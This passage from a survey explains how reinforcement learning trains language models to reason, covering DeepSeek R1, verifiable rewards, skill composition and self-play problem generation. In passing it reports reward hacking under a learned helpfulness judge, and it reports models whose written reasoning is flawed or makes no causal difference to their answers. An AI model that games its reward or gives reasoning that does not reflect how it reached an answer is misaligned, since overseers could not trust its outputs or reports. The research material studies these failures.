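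On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with majority voting. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%, probably from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper.) The model's answers grew much longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. One intermediate version suddenly started using the word "wait" more often when it reconsidered a step.

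The model learned some of this from its pretraining text rather than from rewards. That text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. For the model it released as DeepSeek-R1, the company combined both kinds of training:

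1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning. The first version scored only 59.0% on AIME.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with checkable answers, plus a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance.
3. It sampled new solutions, selected good ones and fine-tuned on them together with other kinds of text.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, adding learned judges of helpfulness and safety for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Longer training with the learned judge of helpfulness could lead to reward hacking.

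The final model scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero, but improved far more at following instructions and in general conversation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since become a standard part of training language models, according to Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. A checker that only compared text would reject 0.5 when the reference answer was 1/2, so modern systems often combine exact matching with symbolic simplification (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

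### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A check on the final answer also accepts solutions that reach the right answer by accident. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example in which a model, asked about two pairs of magnets, mistook two south poles facing each other for an attracting pair but still chose the right option. On CommonsenseQA, random guessing would be right one time in five.

Efforts to get more right answers can also increase how many are reached through faulty reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly instead of giving hints, the model more often reached right answers through bad reasoning, and its written steps eventually became meaningless. Singh and colleagues found that hints led to many more solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning.

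In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain why training can improve reasoning anyway. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions to a problem are sound and 90% of those give the right answer, while flawed solutions do so 20% of the time. Overall, 41% of the answers are right. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of a kind of reasoning is

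(its success rate − the overall success rate) / standard deviation,

which is +1.00 for sound solutions and −0.43 for flawed ones. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average. But about a third of the right answers still come from flawed solutions, and each of them gets the same positive advantage as a sound one.

The formula also implies that training reinforces a flawed shortcut whenever the shortcut succeeds more often than the model does on average. If a shortcut works 60% of the time on this problem, where the average is 41%, training reinforces it until the model's overall success rate on the problem reaches 60%, and discourages it above that.

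Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with a GRPO-style method and had another model judge each solution's reasoning several times. Among solutions with right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the start of training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of these solutions still contained flawed reasoning. The judging model could make mistakes, though the researchers checked some of its assessments by hand.

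#### Reasoning that makes no difference

A model may also settle on an answer before it starts to reason. Yu and colleagues tested for this in Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles and calculations. They cut the written reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's final answer. If the probability hardly changed, the reasoning had little causal importance. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and tested whether a second model could reach the same conclusion from the rest, with and without the question.

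Reinforcement learning made the reasoning less important on 19 of the 40 tasks and less sufficient for the second model on 17. Where importance and sufficiency both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained with reasoning, and slightly better on average. Where at least one was high, the model trained with reasoning scored 18 percentage points higher. So on some tasks the model improves while its written reasoning contributes nothing.

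Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, before reinforcement learning on eight tasks with especially poor reasoning, they fine-tuned the model on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini that omitted the final answers. After reinforcement learning, the measure of causal importance was about 0.4 with 64 examples and 0.05 with none. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples but reached at least 50% with the larger sets of examples.

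The other remedy adds one of the two measures to the reward. This improved both measures, making the reasoning more useful to a reader, but left accuracy about the same. ContextRL checks the reasoning more directly, with a reviewing step that gives flawed reasoning a negative score even when the answer is right. This step can reject lucky guesses, but its errors become part of the reward.

### Learning to reason from ordinary text

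Most text has no answer key, but a model can test its reasoning by whether it helps to predict what comes next. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a document as the visible result of thoughts that its author left out. Their method splits documents into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage X, the model reads the text and writes four candidate thoughts Z that could have led to it. It then selects one at random, with a probability proportional to the weight

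w = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / q(Z | X).

Here p(Z) is the chance that the model would write the thought before seeing the passage, p(X | Z) is the chance of the passage given the thought, and q(Z | X) is the chance of writing the thought after seeing the passage.

Suppose a text asks for the larger of two consecutive squares that differ by 35, and the next passage gives the answer, 324. One candidate thought works out that 2n + 1 = 35, so n = 17 and the larger square is 18². Another just asserts that the answer is 324. With invented probabilities, the weights could be:

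| Thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | q(Z given X) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives the answer | 1% | 50% | 2% | 0.25 |
| Asserts the answer | 0.01% | 90% | 2% | 0.0045 |

If these were the only candidates, the method would choose the derivation 98% of the time. The assertion predicts the passage better, but the model would be very unlikely to generate it without seeing the answer. STaR's hints can also lead the model to work backwards from the answer, and STaR has no such weight to correct for this.

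Ruan and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on mathematical web pages. To start the loop, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote thoughts for 240 million tokens of text. TinyLlama then wrote its own for another 1.9 billion tokens. In each round, the researchers retrained it from the base model on the same text with new thoughts. Its score on MATH rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when they also fine-tuned it on MATH problems. It did much better than a model trained on the plain text with the same total number of training tokens. Choosing among eight candidate thoughts worked better than choosing among four or two, or using only one.

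Good reasoning can make a small amount of text much more useful for training. In a separate test, TinyLlama scored 25.4% on MATH after training on 480 million tokens of text with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, compared with 5.7% after repeated training on the text alone. It scored 11.2% after training on eight billion tokens of fresh text without thoughts.

Over the rounds of self-training, accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model saw only a few examples in its prompt, though it stayed above that of the models trained on plain text. The drop disappeared after fine-tuning on GSM8K, so the model may have become worse at understanding everyday language rather than at calculating.

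## Combining known skills into a new one

Long multiplication combines simpler skills, such as multiplying single digits, adding, and keeping track of place values and carries. Researchers call this skill composition. In the simplest case, a model that can compute f(x) and g(x) separately learns to compute f(g(x)).

Knowing the parts is not enough. Suppose a problem has six parts and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If it always attempts the right combination, it solves the problem with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. In general, its chance of success is

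(chance of attempting the right combination) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pᵢ is its accuracy on part i. A model that attempts the right combination only 10% of the time succeeds 5.3% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each part to 99% would improve this to 9.4%, while attempting the right combination 90% of the time would improve it to 48%.

Reinforcement learning on whole problems can make the right combination more frequent, but some attempts have to succeed first.

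### Composing string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model 25 functions that change a string of letters, then trained it to combine them. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16. One removes vowels, and another reduces repeated neighbouring letters to one. The order matters, because removing the vowels from "noon" and then reducing the repeats gives "n", but reducing the repeats first gives "non" and then "nn".

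In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B read the code of one function at a time and worked out its effect on random strings. The researchers then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its correct solutions, so it had to remember what each function did. The second stage used reinforcement learning on one set of functions and rewarded the model only for the right final string. The tests combined the other functions, which the model had practised only one at a time.

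| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy with four functions from 1% to about 15%. With five functions, the trained model beat the first-stage model by 4 percentage points on a single attempt and by about 25 points when each had around 1,000 attempts. The gap grew with more attempts, so the first-stage model was not merely less reliable on these problems.

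Accuracy still fell faster than it would if errors were independent. At 80% accuracy per function, the model would then solve 64% of pairs and 51% of triples, but it solved only 27% of triples. This may be partly because some functions lengthen the string, for example by repeating it or putting brackets around every letter, so the next function has more characters to process.

Yuan and colleagues had another model classify the answers to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half the answers ignored the composition, and over a third misunderstood how the functions fitted together. Afterwards, none ignored it, and the most common failure was a mistake in applying a single function. Training on single functions alone left the earlier failures almost unchanged.

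#### Transfer to another task

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks but used reinforcement learning only on the string task. On puzzles with three numbers, accuracy was 17% before reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single string functions and 35% after training that included pairs of them. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basic skills of Countdown failed completely.

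The model may have transferred a general habit of working through several steps before answering, rather than a specific ability to nest functions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

#### Why fine-tuning on correct solutions did worse

Fine-tuning on correct samples approximates reinforcement learning, so the large difference between their results needs an explanation. Lucky answers may be part of it. A model that ignores one of two functions still gets the right string if that function happens to change nothing, as when it removes vowels from "xbh". Both methods reinforce these solutions, but reinforcement learning also penalises the many cases where ignoring a function gives a wrong answer. Another difference is that reinforcement learning draws new samples much more often. Yuan and colleagues did not test which of these differences matters.

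*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* found a similar difference for chains of rules that rewrite symbols. Fine-tuning on correct samples helped early and then levelled off, while the model trained with reinforcement learning went on to solve problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

### A task where reinforcement learning did not help

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found no such gain in a different task. Their problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, written as symbols such as e7. Results wrap around after 10, so 7 + 6 gives 2. In some problems, the model must find the result of applying several additions and multiplications to a starting number. In others, it is given the result and must find the starting number.

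A composed problem joins several problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B on solved problems, one with two-part composed problems included and the other with only separate problems. Both models then went through reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The model that had seen composed problems during fine-tuning improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, even though it could solve the individual parts.

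Another experiment on the same arithmetic supports their view that reinforcement learning works with methods the model already has. A solver can apply the operations forwards from the start or undo them backwards from the result. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned models on one method or on a random mixture, using problems of two to five steps. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps:

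| Methods in the fine-tuning examples | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The third model learned to work forwards when given the starting number and backwards when given the result. The other two got better at the method they already had, where there was room to improve, but never learned the other method.

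### What could explain the conflict

The most important difference is probably how hard the problems were when reinforcement learning began. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, some of which the model could already solve. If it solved 10% of them, 81% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three to five parts. If the model without composed examples solved 0.1% of these, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and it would have almost nothing to learn from.

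The settings also favoured Yuan and colleagues, who used 16 attempts per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used eight attempts, a small penalty and a lower sampling temperature, which keeps a model closer to its most likely outputs. But doubling the number of attempts at most doubles the chance of seeing a success, so the extra attempts can't make up for a success rate near zero.

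The two models had also seen different data before reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues wrote their problems as Python code with nested function calls, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The function names were new, but Llama had almost certainly read a lot of code with nested calls. The symbol arithmetic model was much smaller, and its problems used an unusual format. It had also been trained on about 2,000 solutions 20 times, which may have made it rely heavily on their layout. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained only a small add-on during reinforcement learning, but Thinking Machines' results suggest this is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

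*Compositional Self-Improvement* gives evidence that the starting success rate matters for reinforcement learning. Its researchers trained a small transformer on chains of one or two of Yuan and colleagues' functions, then used reinforcement learning on chains of five. The model never sampled a correct answer, so it received no reward. In a second run, they first had the model apply the five functions one at a time, feeding each answer into the next function, and fine-tuned it briefly on the resulting chains. Only 77% of these chains were right, but reinforcement learning then improved the model steadily with half as much generated text.

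That model had seen composed examples from the start, but chains of two functions were too different from chains of five. In the same study, a language model that wrote Python programs made from three functions could already learn from direct reinforcement learning, and the warm-up mainly saved computation. The model reached 55.6% with the warm-up on half the budget, and 54.3% without it on the full budget.

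Composed examples seem to matter because they make the first successes possible, and moderately difficult problems may do the same. A direct test would be to use reinforcement learning on two-part problems in the symbol arithmetic without first giving the model any composed examples.

### Practising the parts or the whole

Even where reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills, practising each skill separately doesn't seem to be enough. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and they often reached over 69% accuracy on each, but the gains rarely carried over to problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that included no problems combining the skills.

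*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested the point more systematically, using operations on data structures, which are ways of arranging data in a computer. One model practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, while another practised sequences of operations. Both trained for the same number of steps.

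Training on sequences of operations improved accuracy on sequences and usually on single operations too. Training on single operations improved accuracy on single operations but helped little with sequences. It helped least when a task alternated between insertions and deletions, or required computing several branches and combining their results. The comparison somewhat favours training on sequences, because each sequence contains several operations to practise. The same pattern appeared in a small test where models called software functions, either one or several per request.

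He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound. Let ε be the model's error rate on single operations in training. Its chance of failing a sequence is at most

C × ε,

where C measures how poorly the single-operation examples cover the situations that come up in sequences. For each situation, divide the average number of times it occurs in a sequence by its share of the single-operation examples. C is the largest of these ratios.

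If the single-operation examples cover the situations in a 20-step sequence in the right proportions, C is 20, so an error rate of 1% allows at most a 20% chance of failing the sequence. But if every sequence includes a situation that makes up only one in 1,000 examples, C is at least 1,000. A model that always fails in that situation, and nowhere else, would have an error rate of only 0.1% on single operations but would fail every sequence.

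Errors don't accumulate in the other direction. If a mistake in the first step ruins the whole sequence, a model that solves 95% of sequences must get at least 95% of first steps right. But composed training helped only modestly with tasks that needed skills absent from the training, such as working with data in several dimensions.

### Which combinations a model learns first

Composed problems with the same number of parts can differ greatly in difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* by training Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers and sorting the solutions by structure. Random puzzle generators produce simple structures more often, since they can reach A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. The researchers therefore balanced the training puzzles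 across structures.

With four numbers, the last operation to be carried out can join two pairs, or it can join a single number to a group of three. For solutions that end with a division, the table gives the share of the models' answers of each structure that were correct:

| Structure | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers ÷ two numbers | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three numbers ÷ one number | 77% | 77% | 83% |
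| One number ÷ three numbers | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The models learned balanced structures first and had the most trouble when the complicated part came last. For example, one way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). Because the model writes from left to right, it has to commit to dividing 8 before it writes the divisor. Models that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on supplied solutions learned the structures in a different order, which suggests that such solutions are hard partly because a model has to find them by trial and error.

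The models also learned structures missing from their training puzzles. The researchers removed every puzzle based on A ÷ B + C, including four-number extensions. The base model could write such expressions but rarely used them for the puzzles that needed them. After training on the other structures, the 1.5B model used this one correctly, first with three numbers and then with four. This is stronger evidence of recombination than success on longer chains, which might only require repeating the same procedure more times.

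Park and colleagues looked for the same preference in a model that writes formal proofs. Among proofs that split into two parts, the harder part came second in 35% of the fine-tuning examples and 29% of the proofs the model wrote after reinforcement learning. This is only indirect evidence, because the researchers didn't have the model from before reinforcement learning.

### Chaining existing problems

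Composed problems don't have to be artificial. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, made them from an existing collection of about 12,000 mathematics problems. The answer to one problem determines a number in the next. For example, "How many primes are there below 20?" and "What is the sum of the first five odd numbers?" could become:

*Let X be the number of primes below 20, and let Y be 3 less than X. What is the sum of the first Y odd numbers?*

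X is 8, Y is 5, and the answer is 25. The second problem already had this answer, so the new problem doesn't need a separate answer key.

The method reuses problems that have become too easy. When a 4B model trained on the original collection, the share of problems it solved on every attempt rose to about 75%, and such problems give GRPO nothing to learn from. Xu and colleagues used a language model to write and check about 199,000 two-problem chains, then compared training on them with training on the original problems. The average accuracy on six sets of ordinary mathematics and science questions was:

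| Qwen3 model | Original problems | 12,000 chains | 199,000 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 28.1% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| 8B | 31.2% | 33.6% | 34.9% |
| 14B | 37.5% | 40.9% | 41.8% |
| 30B | 29.2% | 40.7% | 39.7% |

The 30B model's gain looks large partly because it did poorly with the original problems, scoring below the 14B model. The other models had smaller but consistent gains.

Two controls show that the link between the problems matters. When the researchers put two unrelated problems into one prompt, the 4B model averaged only 24.8%. When they gave it the answer to the first problem, it averaged 28.0%, about the same as with the original collection. With a real chain, the model has to solve the first problem to get the second one right, so checking the final answer also indirectly checks an intermediate result. Only 0.43% of the solutions the researchers analysed reached the right final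 answer with a wrong answer to the first problem.

Training on chains of two also improved accuracy on chains of three. The 4B model solved 69.4% of these, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. Longer chains worked best as a later stage. Training the 4B model on chains of three from the start gave an average of 29.8% on the ordinary questions, slightly lower than training on chains of two. Training on single problems, then chains of two, then chains of three gave 36.4%, though this also involved more training.

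### What the base model must already have

The first requirement is that the model already performs the component skills reliably. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, small transformers learned to find routes through single rooms, then trained on longer routes assembled from their own single-room answers. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average accuracy of 80.9% on routes through two to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% ended with 19.4%.

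The model must also be able to combine the skills, which can take practice even when it knows each one well. The same researchers taught a 2B language model 119 variants of computer commands, then trained it to join some of them into sequences. After three rounds, it got 88% of sequences right when all their commands had appeared in training sequences. Accuracy fell to 73% when the model had practised one of the commands only on its own, and to 46% when this was true of all the commands.

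Finally, the model must sometimes attempt the right combination. It can learn to do so from pretraining, from a few composed examples or by starting with short combinations. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that recognising the composition and matching each skill to the right step were crucial even when a model had only examples in its prompt and no training.

When a loop composes its own answers, those answers must also cover everything the model needs to learn. *Compositional Self-Improvement* shows this with a model that must find the longest run of one repeated symbol. The loop joined two strings and used the longer of their two longest runs as the answer. For 01111 and 11200, this gives a run of four, although the joined string contains a run of six. Filtering out such cases removed the wrong answers, but the model still failed almost every time a run across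 the join was three or more symbols longer than the longest run in either half.

A similar filter did not cause the same harm on addition problems. It removed every sum with a carry between the two joined blocks, but the model still learned to solve such sums, probably because it had practised carrying within the blocks.

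## Models that write their own problems

The loops described so far all use problems from outside the model. Scripts generated the sums and mazes, and people wrote the competition questions. A fixed collection becomes less useful for training as the model learns to solve the problems in it. Xu and colleagues got more use out of one collection by chaining its problems together. Other researchers have the model write the problems as well as the answers.

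### What the two roles get rewards for

Most of these loops give a language model two roles. The *proposer* writes problems, and the *solver* attempts each one several times. A checker or a vote decides which attempts count as right, and reinforcement learning trains both roles. The two roles can share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts, or each can use its own copy of the model.

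The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward is harder to design. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) traces the scheme to robotics, where the proposer got a reward whenever the solver failed. With a language model, that reward would favour impossible or meaningless questions. Rewarding the proposer when the solver succeeds would favour questions like 1 + 1. The proposer therefore gets a reward for problems that the solver answers correctly only some of the time.

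Suppose the solver answers a question correctly with probability p. Its reward then has a mean of p and a variance of

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(0 − p)² = p(1 − p).

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of its 0-or-1 reward is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. This variance matters because GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same problem. With eight attempts, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is 99% if p is 0.5, but only 34% if p is 0.05 or 0.95.

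Three projects from 2025 used this idea to reward the proposer in different ways. Chen and colleagues give a reward of 1 when some, but not all, of the solver's answers agree. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, but gives zero if the solver always or never succeeds. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is highest when p is 50%.

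| Share of attempts that count as right | Variance | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards differ most for hard problems. A problem the solver gets right 10% of the time leaves more room for improvement than one it gets right half the time, but the solver needs more attempts to learn from it.

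A proposer could also keep repeating one good question, so Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty for similar questions in the same batch. If six of ten answers to a question agree, its reward before the penalty is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the question belongs to a group of 32 similar questions in a batch of 128, the penalty is 32/128 = 0.25, which leaves 0.55.

### When a vote replaces the checker

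Self-Questioning Language Models starts from a single prompt that names a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. A proposer writes questions on that topic, and a solver answers them. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver answers each question four times, and the most common answer counts as right. For programming, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes.

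With this method, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on word problems with linear equations. A programming version of the model improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on competition problems. These are the best test scores within 100 training steps, averaged over three runs, so they are probably slightly too high.

Some of the improvement came from learning to present answers correctly. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the format, the model reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations. Learning the format therefore accounts for little of the gain in multiplication but most of the gain in algebra. The model could already multiply fairly well, so the experiment made an existing skill more reliable rather than building a new one from addition.

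The proposer's questions became harder during training, going from 563 + 247 − 189 at first to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 steps. The solver rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answered 235, although the correct result is about 235.7. If most of the solver's samples round down, 235 wins the vote and the solver is rewarded for a wrong answer.

#### Labels that get worse

R-Zero uses separate models for the proposer and the solver and trains them in turn. In each round, the proposer first learns to write questions that the solver answers inconsistently. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. Huang and colleagues keep a question if three to seven of its ten answers match the most common one. The solver then trains to give that most common answer, called the *pseudo-label*.

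After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven sets of mathematics problems rose from 42.6% to 49.9%. The model also improved on general reasoning questions, from 26.3% to 31.2%, although the proposer wrote only mathematics problems.

Meanwhile, the pseudo-labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues compared them with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o on 200 questions per round, and the share that matched fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The questions were getting harder. The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but 47% of the third round's.

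The reward probably contributes to the problem. A 50% success rate indicates the right difficulty when a reliable checker grades the answers, but when the label comes from a vote, it means that half the answers disagree with the label. Labels with so little support are the least trustworthy. An ambiguous question can also divide the answers as much as a difficult one. The minimum of three matching answers removes some ambiguous questions, and without the filter the average on general reasoning questions fell to 26.7%.

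In a second comparison, with 500 questions and labels checked by Google's Gemini, Huang and colleagues also tried using one model for both roles:

| Round | Separate models: labels right | Separate models: mathematics score | One model: labels right | One model: mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
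| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% |

The separate models still improved in the third round, when more than half the labels were wrong, but a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters started to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the decline, and Huang and colleagues suspect a loss of variety also contributes.

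#### Writing all the questions in advance

*The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crescent, a method that doesn't train the proposer. Llama3-8B-Instruct writes 75,000 school word problems from one short instruction, with no examples. If a new problem is too similar to an earlier one, the model gets both and has to change the new one. It then answers each problem five times, and Sun and colleagues fine-tune it on the most common answers. The method uses no outside problems or checker, though a small separate model measures how similar the problems are.

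On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 63.3% when the prompt contained just the question, but only from 75.8% to 77.6% when it also contained five solved examples. So the original model could already solve most of these problems, and the training mainly made it do so without examples. GPT-4o classified 86% of the newly solved problems as due to better reasoning and 14% as due to better formatting, but better reasoning can mean more reliable use of an existing skill.

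With five examples in the prompt, training lowered the model's accuracy from 75.8% to 73.0% when Sun and colleagues left out the vote, and to 71.1% when they instead left out the step that removes similar problems. Generating more than 75,000 problems brought no further gain.

### Problems that are easy to make and hard to solve

A proposer can easily write some problems by starting from the answer, so the answer is reliable even if the proposer couldn't solve the problem itself. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8,051 in one step. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes much longer, but checking a proposed pair takes only one multiplication.

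Absolute Zero does this with computer programs. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The program must finish without an error, avoid certain risky software packages and give the same output twice. Zhao and colleagues then turn programs, inputs and outputs into three kinds of problem:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
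- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Python can check every answer. For the second kind of problem, it runs the program on the proposed input and accepts any input that gives the right output. For the third kind, it also tests the new program on examples the solver hasn't seen.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the loop could have started without it. But the model had already learned Python from large amounts of human-written code in its original training.

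Qwen2.5-7B-Coder rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests. Its average across the two subjects, 50.4%, was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. Larger models gained more, with the 3B model improving by 5.7 points, the 7B by 10.2 and the 14B by 13.2.

The improvement in mathematics is surprising because the model practised only on programs. Models that other researchers trained on human programming problems improved by just 0.65 points in mathematics. But four of those six models started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0%, so they had less to gain. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% with Absolute Zero, close to what Qwen's developers achieved with instruction tuning. Some of the gain may therefore come from drawing out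 mathematics the model had already learned.

*MM-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to images. A proposer invents a visual scene and questions about it, a second role writes code that draws the scene, and the solver answers the questions from the picture.

#### Breaking software and repairing it

Bugs are another problem that is easier to make than to solve. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter model access to real software projects. In one role, the model deletes code or reverses an earlier change, then weakens the project's tests so they no longer detect the damage. In the other, it sees the missing parts of the tests and has to repair the program until all the tests pass.

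Before a bug enters training, automatic checks confirm that the tests passed on the original code and that the bug makes some of them fail. They also undo the changes one file at a time, to make sure that every changed file contributes to the bug. The proposer gets −1 if a bug fails these checks. If the bug is valid and the solver repairs it in a share s of its attempts, the reward is

1 − 1.8s,

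or −0.8 if the solver always or never succeeds. A bug that the solver repairs in one attempt out of ten earns 0.82, while one that it repairs in nine out of ten earns −0.62.

Training on bugs it made itself raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. Throughout training, it did better than a model that practised on the same projects with problem descriptions and tests written by people. The problems in both collections were described in ordinary language, which the self-made bugs never included.

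When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model for bugs, it made trivial ones, such as changing a 0 to a 1, and the solver learned less from them. Telling the model to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and telling it to reverse old code changes as well worked best. People therefore still had to decide what makes a problem useful.

Failed attempts can become new problems too. If the solver's repair doesn't work, the resulting broken program is a new bug, often a more natural one than a deleted function. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2026) uses unfinished attempts as the main source of tasks. The method trains a model to revise its own solutions, starting from the most informative of these attempts, so the collection of tasks can grow from a single problem. In competition mathematics, tool use and machine-learning engineering, the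 trained models kept improving their solutions for more steps than they had typically taken in training.

### How much the proposer's training adds

Several of these studies also tested a proposer that never receives any training of its own:

| Test | Before | With an untrained proposer | With a trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: multiplication | 79.1% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Chen and colleagues: linear equations | 44.0% | 56.3% | 60.0% |
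| Chen and colleagues: programming | 32.0% | 34.3% | 39.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues: programming and mathematics, 7B | 39.8% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| Huang and colleagues: mathematics, 4B | 42.6% | 45.0% | 49.9% |
| Huang and colleagues: mathematics, 8B | 48.6% | 52.1% | 53.7% |

Training the proposer helped in all six cases, but in four of them most of the gain came without it. Wei and colleagues found that rewarding the proposer for bugs of the right difficulty worked almost the same as rewarding it for any valid bug. They suggest this is because a success rate measured from a few attempts is too noisy, and because a single number gives the proposer little information about what made a bug hard.

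Variety can matter more than difficulty. Absolute Zero prompts the proposer with some of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. Removing those examples lowered the average score by 3.0 points, twice the drop from leaving the proposer untrained. In Self-Questioning Language Models, generating 6,400 arithmetic questions before training led to less varied questions and worse results than generating them during training, even though the prompt specified a range of difficulties.

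#### Rewarding progress instead of difficulty

A problem of moderate difficulty can still be useless, for example if it tests an irrelevant skill. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan et al., 2026) therefore rewards the proposer for how much its problems improve the solver's performance on other, harder problems.

They collected competition problems that Llama 3.2 3B had failed in all 128 attempts. The proposer writes sets of 64 problems with answers, and a copy of the solver trains briefly on each set. The reward for set X is

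R(X) = accuracy on hard problems after training on X − accuracy before.

The solver then returns to its earlier state, unless the proposer's recent rewards have been high enough for the improved copy to replace it. The proposer has no access to the hard problems, so it can't copy them or reveal their answers.

Training directly on the hard problems brought little improvement, because the model almost never solved one. Adding the self-written problems made the model four times as likely to solve a held-out problem from the MATH collection in one attempt, and twice as likely to solve it within 32 attempts. On the HARP collection, the factors were 2 and 1.5. These relative gains are large, but the initial success rates were very low.

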